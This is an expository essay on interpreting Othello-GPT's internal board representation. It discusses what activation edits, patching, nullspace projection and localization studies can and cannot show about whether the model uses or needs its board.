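As of October 2026, no one seems to have measured either compensation or ordinary recomputation in Othello-GPT. Ahmad and colleagues' design would be easy to apply there, because Nanda's method of multiplying a tile's coordinate by −X already allows edits of different strengths, from X = −1, which leaves the tile unchanged, to X = 1, which flips it. For each value of X, researchers would measure how much every later layer adds along the tile's direction.

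If a layer adds the same amount at every edit strength, it isn't reacting to the edit, and a disc that returns to its old colour does so because the layer's usual contribution outweighs the edit. If the amount added towards the old colour grows in proportion to the edit's strength, the layer is opposing the edit. A sudden rise past some strength would suggest a backup. Proportional growth could also come from recomputation, since the layer might work out the colour from the moves and add the difference between that and the current reading. Repeating the measurement with attention to the earlier positions blocked would show whether the layer needs the moves to do this.

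## What does a successful edit show about whether the board is used?

A successful edit shows that changing the board inside the model changes its moves. It's tempting to conclude that the model normally works out its moves from this board, or even that it couldn't play without it. Those are separate claims, and they need different evidence:

- *Control*: an edit to the representation changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board. The editing test measures this directly.
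- *Use*: in an ordinary game, the model computes its moves through this representation. An edit supports this only if it resembles what happens in ordinary games and leaves later layers to work out the new moves.
- *Necessity*: the model can't get the moves right without the representation. Testing this means removing the information instead of replacing it.

Li and colleagues claim in their abstract only that the representation can control the output, but in their conclusion they also claim that the model uses the board, writing that it maintains the board to produce its moves.

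An edit could control the moves even if the model doesn't use its board, because the edit might send the computation down a route that the model never takes in real games. A model could also use its board without needing it, if it has a shortcut to fall back on. And an edit could fail even though the model uses its board, because the edit misses a second copy or because later layers recompute the tile. A failed single-layer edit therefore shows that this edit doesn't control the moves, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses its board.

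### Replacing everything at one layer

Some edits succeed whether or not the model uses its board. For example, suppose we run the model on a 20-move game, A, through layer 4, then replace all 20 vectors with the layer 4 vectors from another 20-move game, B. Layers 5 to 8 then receive exactly the input they had in game B, so the model predicts the same moves as it does for game B.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a set of vectors a *cut* if those vectors, together with whatever is the same in both runs, determine the output. The vectors at all positions in one layer form a *complete cut* if the two inputs have the same length. They prove that replacing a complete cut has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. This replacement would also work in a model that kept only the list of moves, so its success is no evidence of a board.

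The 20 vectors contain 10,240 numbers, and a one-tile edit changes only one vector along one direction. If the later layers ignored that direction, the edit would not affect the moves, so its success is evidence that they don't ignore it.

A failed edit is harder to interpret, because most of the layer still fits the old game. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in which a language model processes two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Both words affect whether the model continues with "great" or "terrible". Replacing the vector for either word alone after an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as replacing the whole layer, but this weaker effect doesn't show that the model fails to use one of the words.

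Sometimes a single position is a cut by itself, as in Hazineh and colleagues' two-move test, where only the last vector differs between the two runs.

### A tile with two copies

Suppose a model keeps two copies of the state of D4, *a* and *b*. Each is 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. A certain move is legal only if D4 is mine, and a later layer treats the move as legal if

*a + b > 0.5*

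These are the results of several edits:

| Real state of D4 | Edit | a | b | a + b | The model treats the move as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yours | None | −1 | −1 | −2 | Illegal |
| Yours | Change a to mine | 1 | −1 | 0 | Illegal |
| Yours | Change b to mine | −1 | 1 | 0 | Illegal |
| Yours | Change both to mine | 1 | 1 | 2 | Legal |
| Mine | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Legal |
| Mine | Change a to yours | −1 | 1 | 0 | Illegal |
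| Mine | Remove a | 0 | 1 | 1 | Legal |
| Mine | Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Illegal |

When the disc is yours, an edit succeeds only when it changes both copies. A researcher who had found only copy *a* would see no effect from editing it and might conclude that this copy was a by-product, although the model adds up both copies in every game. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that overwriting a feature may do nothing if the model also represents it elsewhere or has a backup.

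When the disc is mine, changing one copy is enough, so the same kind of edit can fail to make a move legal but succeed in making it illegal. If the threshold were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the edit would succeed in making a move legal but could fail to make it illegal. The original benchmark can't reveal this difference because its top-N rule always produces equal numbers of the two kinds of error. Lee and colleagues' probability cutoff could reveal it.

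The last two rows show that the model doesn't need copy *a*, even though it uses it, but it does need at least one of the two copies.

In a transformer, the second copy might be at an earlier position, in which case repeating the edit helps. But it might also lie along another direction in the same vector. If the probe's direction misses that copy, repeating the edit eight times won't change it.

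### One layer or every layer?

A single edit after an early or middle layer changes a tile's colour, but later layers still have to combine the new colour with the colours around it and find the legal moves. If the model then predicts the right moves, it's hard to explain why unless those layers read the tile. However, a single edit can miss other copies of the tile's colour.

An all-layer edit reaches more copies, but it also changes the vector after layer 8. The move scores are computed from that vector alone, by one last linear step, so replacing it entirely would guarantee success. Nanda and colleagues changed it along only one direction, which doesn't guarantee success. But their edit could in principle have changed the move scores directly, without any layer computing anything from the new board.

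There is a good reason to doubt that this explains their results. Adding a fixed vector just before a linear step changes the move scores by fixed amounts:

*new scores = old scores + α × (last linear step applied to the tile's direction)*

The added term is the same in every game, apart from a rescaling that affects all moves alike. But flipping a disc affects legal moves differently in different games. Suppose D4 changes from yours to mine, and B4 is empty. If C4 is yours, B4 becomes legal, because a disc there would trap C4 against D4. If C4 is mine, the flip doesn't make B4 legal. In the games Nanda looked at, legal and illegal moves differed by about 9 in log-probability. If the added term directly raised B4's log-probability by 9, B4 would look legal in both games, even though the flip makes it legal only in the first.

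Across 1,000 varied cases, a direct push should therefore often go wrong. The all-layer edit averaged 0.10 errors per case, so at most 50 of the 1,000 cases contained any error. Some layer must have combined the edited tile with its neighbours. (The argument is weaker for Li and colleagues' gradient edits, which can push in a different direction in each game. For those, the main evidence is that edits confined to the last layers did worse.)

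Karvonen's chess results support the same conclusion. His best edit to one middle layer achieved about 90% of the gain from editing four layers, so most of the effect doesn't depend on editing the last ones.

Success from editing one middle layer is better evidence that the model uses its board than success from editing every layer, because the single edit can't write the answer directly. Failure when every layer is edited is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the board, since it rules out more hidden copies. Repeating the edit only after layers 4 to 6 would have some of the advantages of both designs. It would overwrite old information that arrives in those layers and still leave the model two layers to work out the moves.

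### Swapping a tile between two games

An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, replaces an activation with its value from another run of the model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how Geiger and colleagues use this method in a framework called causal abstraction. Researchers start with a simple program that might explain the network and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They then make the same change to a variable and its matching part, and check whether the program and the network give the same result.

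For Othello-GPT, the program could compute 64 tile states from the list of moves, then compute the legal moves from the tiles. A test of one tile would go like this:

1. Run the model on games A and B, which have the same number of moves.
2. Measure how far the last vector points along D4's mine/yours direction in each run.
3. Run game A again and give the vector the value from game B.
4. Give the program game A's board with D4 taken from game B, and compute the legal moves.
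5. Compare these with the moves the model predicts.

With a direction *d* of length 1, the edit in the third step is

*new vector = old vector + (value in game B − value in game A) × d*

If the value is −4 in game A and 3 in game B, the edit adds 7 along *d*. The experimenter does not tune the edit's strength, and the model produced the new value in a real game. Success with this edit is therefore better evidence that the model uses the board than success with an arbitrarily large edit.

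The framework also requires more than one kind of swap. If the program describes the model correctly, the two should still match when we swap two tiles or ten, or take the tiles from different games. A test that flips only single discs covers a small part of these swaps.

Millière and Buckner describe an early experiment of this type by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021). Li and her colleagues gave their models short texts in which someone empties one of several beakers. They then combined the vectors from two texts so that two beakers should count as empty, a situation neither text described. The model's next instructions fitted that situation more often than without the edit, though not always. The same procedure didn't have this effect in a network with random weights, so the edit alone didn't supply the answer.

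### When part of a vector does more than the whole

Makelov and colleagues show that swapping a value from one input into another can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use the edited direction. They call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when the direction combines a *disconnected* part, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, with an unrelated *dormant* part, which could change the output but is the same for both inputs.

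Take a vector with just two numbers. The first is disconnected and the second is dormant. For input A the vector is (1, 0), and for input B it is (−1, 0). Now swap the value from A into B along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2:

*(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)*

The dormant number is now 1, so the output changes. Replacing the whole vector gives (1, 0), which leaves the dormant number at 0 and the output unchanged. The edit therefore changes the output through a route that neither input uses, so it doesn't show that the direction carries the difference between A and B to the output.

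Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models that had to complete a sentence with the right name or recall a fact. They looked inside MLPs, where the illusion is especially likely. The hidden layer is usually four times as wide as the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output.

Another possibility is that both parts are active and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation in a published reply.

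Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a test that doesn't depend on who is right. They prove that if one splits a vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector. In the example, swapping along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1). The two swaps change the dormant number by 1 and −1, and swapping the whole vector changes it by 0. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector shifts the output in the opposite direction. A surprisingly large effect is therefore not evidence that a researcher has isolated a concept especially well.

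Such effects are common with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that swapping along it produces the desired output. On a benchmark called CausalGym, directions found this way typically scored two to three times as high as the whole vector. In the film-review model, swapping along the trained direction moved the answer three times as far as changing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared.

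The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem. They change the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions. Their directions come from probes trained to read the board, so training did not select directions for their effect on the moves. A dormant direction carries no information about the board, so including one would not make a probe more accurate.

The effect on the predicted moves did influence the choice of edit strength. Baldwin tuned the strength by hand, and Lee and colleagues tried ten values for each test case. A real game of the same length that leads to the edited board would be a useful reference. If changing one tile moves the predictions further than swapping in the whole vector from that game, the excess comes from the edit and not from the model's normal computation.

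### Controls for a board edit

Researchers often compare an edit with a random one of the same size, much as the taxi experiment used random intersections. This control matters less for the Othello benchmark, because a random edit is unlikely to rank exactly the right moves first. It would matter more in the chess test that deletes a piece, where any edit that stopped the model from moving that piece could raise the score. The random edit should also match the total amount added, as the earlier comparison of single and repeated edits showed.

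A more demanding comparison uses the correct direction on a tile that already has the target colour. Suppose the edit pushes D4 towards "mine" in games where D4 is already mine. The edit adds the same vector, but the legal moves should not change. If the predictions change anyway, the direction affects the move scores in some way unrelated to the board.

The other 63 tiles also need checking, since an edit can accidentally flip a second tile, as Baldwin's edit to A1 flipped B2. Reading all the tiles after each later layer would reveal any such flips.

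Li and colleagues have some evidence that their edits have specific effects. They changed each tile in turn, starting at layer 4, and measured how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random play, the tiles that made the move legal nearly always mattered more than the others. In the model trained on championship games, many tiles unrelated to legality also had an effect, as one would expect if that model also predicts which moves are good. A crude disturbance would be unlikely to produce this difference between the models.

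The error count can also miss edits that go too far. Suppose a board has ten legal moves and an edit gives one of them 90% of the probability. The error count is still 0 if the other nine rank above all the illegal moves. But a model trained on random play should normally give the ten moves roughly equal probabilities. Tanyel and Ayvaz make the same point about accuracy scores, which don't show how far the output has passed the threshold. Comparing the full set of probabilities would solve the problem.

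Unreachable boards test a model beyond the activations that real inputs produce, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* recommends. But no real game can supply a vector for comparison, and the edit may put the model into states it never normally enters. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and colleagues showed in 2026 that such edits can activate hidden pathways. Unreachable boards are therefore a good test of how general the control is, but reachable boards are better for finding out what the model does in ordinary games.

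### Taking the board away

None of the edits so far tests whether the model needs the board, because each one replaces the board with a different one. Even erasing a disc marks the tile as empty. A test of need has to remove all of the model's information about the tile.

Millière and Buckner describe a method for this called *iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel and colleagues developed in 2020. Researchers train a linear probe, remove the directions it uses from every vector, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe can recover the information, then let the model finish its prediction. If the model performs worse, they infer that the information mattered.

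This is practical for a single tile. A linear probe has three sets of weights per tile, but only the differences between them affect its answer, so each round removes two directions. For the whole board, a round could remove up to 64 × 2 = 128 of the 512 dimensions, and four rounds could remove all 512. The model would then fail whether or not it needed the board. A fair comparison would be to remove the same number of random directions and measure how much worse the model gets.

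The choice between one layer and all of them causes much the same trouble for removal. If later layers recompute the tile from the moves, good performance doesn't show that the model can do without it. Removing the tile after every layer would prevent this, but removal after the last layers might also delete move scores that overlap with the tile's directions.

Whether the board is necessary also depends on how well the model has to play. Hazineh and colleagues' smallest model, with one layer and one attention head, predicts legal moves about 95% of the time. If removing the board reduced Othello-GPT's rate of legal moves from 99.99% to 95%, the board would be necessary for near-perfect play but not for mostly legal play. The board may also be necessary at some points in the game and not at others. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the first few moves, and near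 the end it often finds the legal moves before the probes can read the whole board.

### Two published readings

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), two of the three researchers behind the taxi study, discuss both Othello teams' edits in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They conclude that the model is "relying on its internal representation of the board" and not just predicting each move from the previous ones.

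If "relying on" means use, the conclusion is reasonable, but the success of the edits isn't enough to establish it. Under the definition of representation that Beckmann and Queloz adopt, a feature must play a causal role, and the model must exploit it in a way that explains the model's success. The edits directly support the first requirement. Support for the second comes from details of the results, such as the same flip having different consequences on different boards and edits failing when made too late. If "relying on" means that the model needs the board, the edits don't test the conclusion.

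Beckmann and Queloz write that the model's reliance on the board seems to falter in end games, because it may switch to simpler rules. But edits still work well there, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model relies on the board. To accept both findings, we have to distinguish control from use or necessity. The board can still change the moves late in the game, even if the model often doesn't need it to find them.

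Millière and Buckner make a slightly stronger claim in one place, that the board "causally determines the model's outputs", though elsewhere they call the evidence for such world models tentative. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* calls a representation *causally complete* if it fixes the output by itself, so that nothing else in the activations makes a difference. A weaker kind of representation affects only some aspect of the output. Flipping discs can show that the board is of the weaker kind, but not that it is causally complete, because the edit leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

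Completeness is possible in Othello because the legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. One could test for it by reversing the usual edit, so that after a middle layer, the vector at the last position keeps its values along the board directions from game A and takes everything else from game B. If the board is complete at that point, the model should still predict the legal moves for game A. But the vectors at earlier positions would still come from game A and could contribute to the prediction, so a strict test would need the same exchange at every position.

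## Where is the board stored if several layers must be edited?

Needing edits at several layers to change one tile doesn't prove that the model stores the board in several places, but it does create a problem for a definition that looks for the board at a single layer. Three of the researchers behind the first Othello-GPT experiment propose this definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, and in an appendix they try to reconcile it with the multi-layer edits.

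### A definition that splits the network in two

The definition splits a network's computation at an intermediate point, Z:

*Z = f₁(input)*

*output = f₂(Z)*

Othello-GPT takes the list of moves as input and outputs the move scores. If the split comes after layer 4, f₁ is layers 1 to 4 and f₂ is everything after them. Z then contains the layer-4 vectors at all positions, because later layers can use any of them.

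Z contains a model of the board if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, recovers the board from it:

*g(Z) = board state*

Two more conditions exclude trivial cases. First, an equally simple function must not be able to compute the board from the input. As Li and colleagues note, whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, so a record of disc colours counts but a record of empty tiles alone would not. Second, an equally simple function must not be able to compute the board from the output. Othello-GPT meets this condition too, because different boards can have the same legal moves. For example, White has the same three replies after C5 as after D6.

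Li and colleagues' best edits changed the activations at the last position after each of layers 4 to 8. If everything passes through Z after layer 4, changing the board there should be enough, but Z includes the activations at every position, and they edited only one. The edited activations don't separate the input from the output, because attention can carry information around them from the other positions.

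### Does the appendix solve the problem?

The appendix argues that an edit may change only part of Z, so editing the last position after one layer still fits the definition. It adds that one such edit alone had a positive effect, and that editing several layers worked better because the unedited positions pass old information to later layers.

The single edit it relies on is a poor example of this, because it comes after layer 8. No attention runs after that, so leakage can't explain why this edit worked less well than five edits. (The appendix itself notes that after the last layer, Z needs to contain only the last position.)

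Later experiments support the claim better, because single edits to middle layers did change the predicted moves. The appendix suggests that a future method could edit a whole layer at once and have a strong effect. The successful rotation in *MetaOthello*, which probably covered every position, also fits this suggestion, although it changed the names of the moves rather than the board.

The appendix also argues that every layer provides its own Z, so repeated edits each change a different Z. But these Zs are not independent, because the layer-5 vectors depend on the moves only through the layer-4 vectors. A complete change of the board after layer 4 would therefore carry through to the end without further edits. Repeating the edit helps only if each edit is incomplete or too weak.

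The success of repeated edits is weak evidence that every layer has a usable board, although the appendix presents it as support for the probe results on this point. If the model used only the board at layer 5, editing layers 4 to 8 would still work because those edits include layer 5.

Finally, the appendix compares the residual stream to scratch paper and concludes that one layer may be enough to read the board but not to control it. This is reasonable, but it fits almost any result. If one edit works, we can say it was made at the right layer, and if several are needed, we can say other layers were still writing to the stream.

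The definition doesn't determine where the board is stored either. Linear probes classify at least 99% of tiles correctly after each of layers 5 to 8, so all four contain the board to a good approximation. To predict the effects of editing, we need a more specific account of how the layers divide the computation.

### Three ways to store a board

The model might have a *finished store*, in which the board is computed by a middle layer and then stays unchanged for later layers to read. It might instead have a *running record*, in which the layers use the same directions for a given tile but keep adding evidence and correcting mistakes. Or it might use *separate computations*, in which different parts of the network compute tiles or legal moves separately, some without using the shared board.

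These accounts predict different results, assuming that the edits are strong enough and don't disturb other tiles:

| | Finished store | Running record | Separate computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit after a middle layer | Works as well as repeated edits | Works if it outweighs what later layers add | Changes some moves but not others |
| Repeating the edit | Adds little | Makes the change more reliable | Reaches more of the computations, but not those that bypass the board |
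| Best layer to edit | Just after the board is complete | Depends on when the tile's colour settles | Differs between tiles and moves |

The editing results count against an extreme version of the view that the model computes moves separately. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by editing all layers, only about 4% of the baseline errors remained. If many moves had a route that bypassed the board, more of the old predictions should have survived.

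A finished store is harder to distinguish from a running record. In Karvonen's chess model, one edit to a middle layer achieved about 90% of the gain from four edits. Either a finished store or a running record that is nearly complete by that layer would explain this result.

### How much do later layers change?

Nanda and colleagues compared the probes for different layers by cosine similarity, averaged over the 64 tiles and the directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty". They found similar directions across layers and took this as evidence that the model refines its features step by step.

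The similarity between probes at different layers mainly shows that the layers represent the board in the same format. The residual stream carries a direction forward unless a later layer cancels it, so the probes would also be similar if the model finished computing the board in an early layer and never changed it.

The rise in probe accuracy is better evidence of refinement. After layer 1, the mine/yours probe gets 9.1% of tiles wrong, or about 5.8 of the 64. After layer 4 it gets about 1.1 wrong, and after layer 7 about 0.3. Most of the board is therefore in place by layer 4, but later layers still correct about three quarters of the remaining mistakes. (Some of the improvement could come from the board becoming easier for the probe to read, without the model having corrected anything.)

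Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, also found that linear probes become more accurate from layer to layer. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that mark *stable* discs, which no later move can flip. These features were most common in layers 2 to 4. If the layers only added to a growing record, we would not expect the features to become less common after layer 4. But the pattern varied between two random seeds, and the features may represent something simpler, such as discs on edges and in corners.

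### Many rules can share one board

A person following a game would update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that the model can't do this, because each update needs the result of the one before. A 60-move game would take about 60 layers, and the model has only eight, so it has to work out many captures in parallel.

The model seems to work out the board with many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earlier researchers found in a second-layer neuron. If the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

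This rule is only a good guess, because the move to A4 might have captured discs along a column or diagonal and left row 4 unchanged. Other parts of the model then have to correct the guess. If later layers routinely make such corrections, they might also remove an edit that contradicts the moves. The removal would be a side effect of how the model normally computes the board, rather than a special response to damage.

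Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron in the MLPs, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the state of every tile, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each prediction used a series of at most four yes/no tests. In the network's sixth layer (their layer 5, since they count from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

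They then tested whether these neurons affect the moves. For each tile, they chose two patterns of three tiles that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared games containing only that pattern with games containing only the other. For tiles outside the central 4 by 4, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of games with the matching pattern and 7.9% of games with the other.

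So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but the move usually kept much of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis misses other mechanisms. A disc can trap others in up to eight directions, and the selection excluded only one alternative pattern, so part of the explanation may be that some of the moves were also legal for another reason.

The model can keep a single board even if several layers must be edited. A rule in an early layer can write to the same tile directions that a rule in a later layer reads. Hundreds of neurons may each handle a few tiles while sharing one board. The number of rules is evidence about how the model computes the board, but not about how many copies it keeps.

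The end-game results are better evidence of computations that bypass the board, because the legal moves often appear before the probes can read the whole board. Reading the whole board means getting every tile right, which is a strict standard. If a probe is 99% accurate on each tile and its errors are independent, it reads only about 53% of boards without a mistake. But Nanda and colleagues got similar results with looser standards, so the strict standard can't fully explain these results.

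*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* allows for such a mixture. If a network fits the paper's definition only approximately, its model of the world may explain only part of what it does, and rules of thumb may explain the rest.

### Is there a second copy?

Singh and colleagues also tested directly whether the model has more than one copy of the board. They trained linear probes on the vector after the sixth layer, using 50,000 games, and got 99.4% of tiles right on 10,000 others. For each tile, they then removed the two directions that distinguish its three states:

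*remaining vector = vector − its part along the two directions*

If the vector contained a second linear copy along other directions, a new probe should find it. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which Singh and colleagues describe as no better than random. They conclude that the representation is unique.

However, 33% is suspiciously low. Li and colleagues report that always answering "empty" is right for about 53% of tiles, and a new probe should be able to learn at least that. Singh and colleagues don't say whether they gave the three states equal weight, but the 33% would make more sense if they did, because always giving the same answer would then score exactly one third.

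The new probe should also be able to use information about other tiles. For example, a disc can be placed on A1 only if it traps a disc on A2, B1 or B2, so A1 must be empty whenever those three tiles are. If Singh and colleagues removed one tile's directions at a time, as their description suggests, the vector still contained the information about the other tiles. The new probe should then score above one third even with equal weighting. Its failure to do so may mean that the retraining went wrong, not that all the information was gone.

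Even if the result is correct, it covers a single cell of the grid at a time. It would rule out a second linear copy in the same vector, like the one in the earlier example of a tile with two copies. But it wouldn't rule out:

- a copy at an earlier position, which attention could bring back in the next layer;
- evidence that a later layer has yet to add, such as a capture it works out from the moves;
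- a nonlinear copy in the same vector, which a linear probe can't read.

Singh and colleagues tested the changed vector with the new probe but did not run the rest of the model on it. If the tile became readable again after the seventh layer, the model must have recovered it from one of these sources. Running that layer would be a more useful test for editing, because the same sources could restore a disc's old colour after a single edit.

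The evidence best fits a running record of the board. The layers share directions for each tile, and the probes keep getting more accurate after the middle layers. The model probably predicts some late-game moves by separate routes, but editing the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so these routes seem to supplement the record rather than replace it.

### The best place to edit may not be the place of storage

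The layer where an edit works best may not be the layer where a model stores the information. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no connection between where a language model seems to store a fact and where editing that fact works best.

To locate a fact, they used a method called *causal tracing*. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at one place and measure how much of the probability comes back:

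*tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (original − noised)*

If the probability returns to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. Places with a large effect carry information about the fact. By default, Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring layers at a time.

To edit a fact, they mainly used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success by how much the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and tried editing nine different layers.

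Edits at layer 6 had an average success score of 99%, although tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. A larger tracing effect at layer 6 did not predict a better edit there. The correlation was −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look because the average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. "Choice of layer" therefore probably separates the last layer from the rest, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Editing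 five layers instead of one didn't bring the two measures closer together.

Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can override information that the model normally adds at other layers. Likewise, a successful edit after layer 5 of Othello-GPT would show that later layers use the board edited at that point, but not that the model normally finishes computing its board by then.

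The comparison is limited because Hase and colleagues changed weights, which alters a fact for every future input, whereas a board edit changes activations during a single run. A model also stores facts in its weights but has to compute a new board for each game.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. It reports that tracing and editing success rose and fell together across the layers of one model, LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers. These correlations compare averages for different layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts at the same layer. Both results can hold, because tracing could identify a good layer on average and still not help to choose one for a particular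 fact.

The traced location may not be stable either. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which tracing places the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

### Comparing layers by their best edits

The quality of the edit can also make one location look special. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick the 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a "truthful" direction to those heads. This improved the model's answers much more than the same kind of edit to 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect.

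Wang and Veitch then trained the edits to produce truthful answers, instead of taking the directions from average activations. With trained edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training the whole model. Of 24 randomly picked heads, five matched the result for the whole model when edited alone, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. They conclude that a successful edit by itself provides little or no evidence about where a model encodes a behaviour.

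This warning applies less strongly to Othello-GPT. Truthfulness is one general tendency, so the same edit can improve answers to many questions, while an edit that flips a disc has to change different moves on different boards. The Othello directions also come from probes trained to read the board, not from training on the desired moves. But the warning does apply to comparisons between layers. If an edit has a good direction and strength at layer 5 and poor ones at layer 2, it will work better at layer 5 even if the model uses the board equally at both.

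Hase and colleagues' design would work for Othello-GPT with some changes. For each game and tile, researchers would record the first layer after which the probe reads the tile correctly and continues to do so. They would then edit the tile after each layer, searching for the best edit strength each time. If tiles that the probe reads correctly only from later layers are also best edited at later layers, the best place to edit depends on when the model finishes computing the tile. If the best layer is the same for all tiles, it more likely depends on how many layers it takes to compute the moves.
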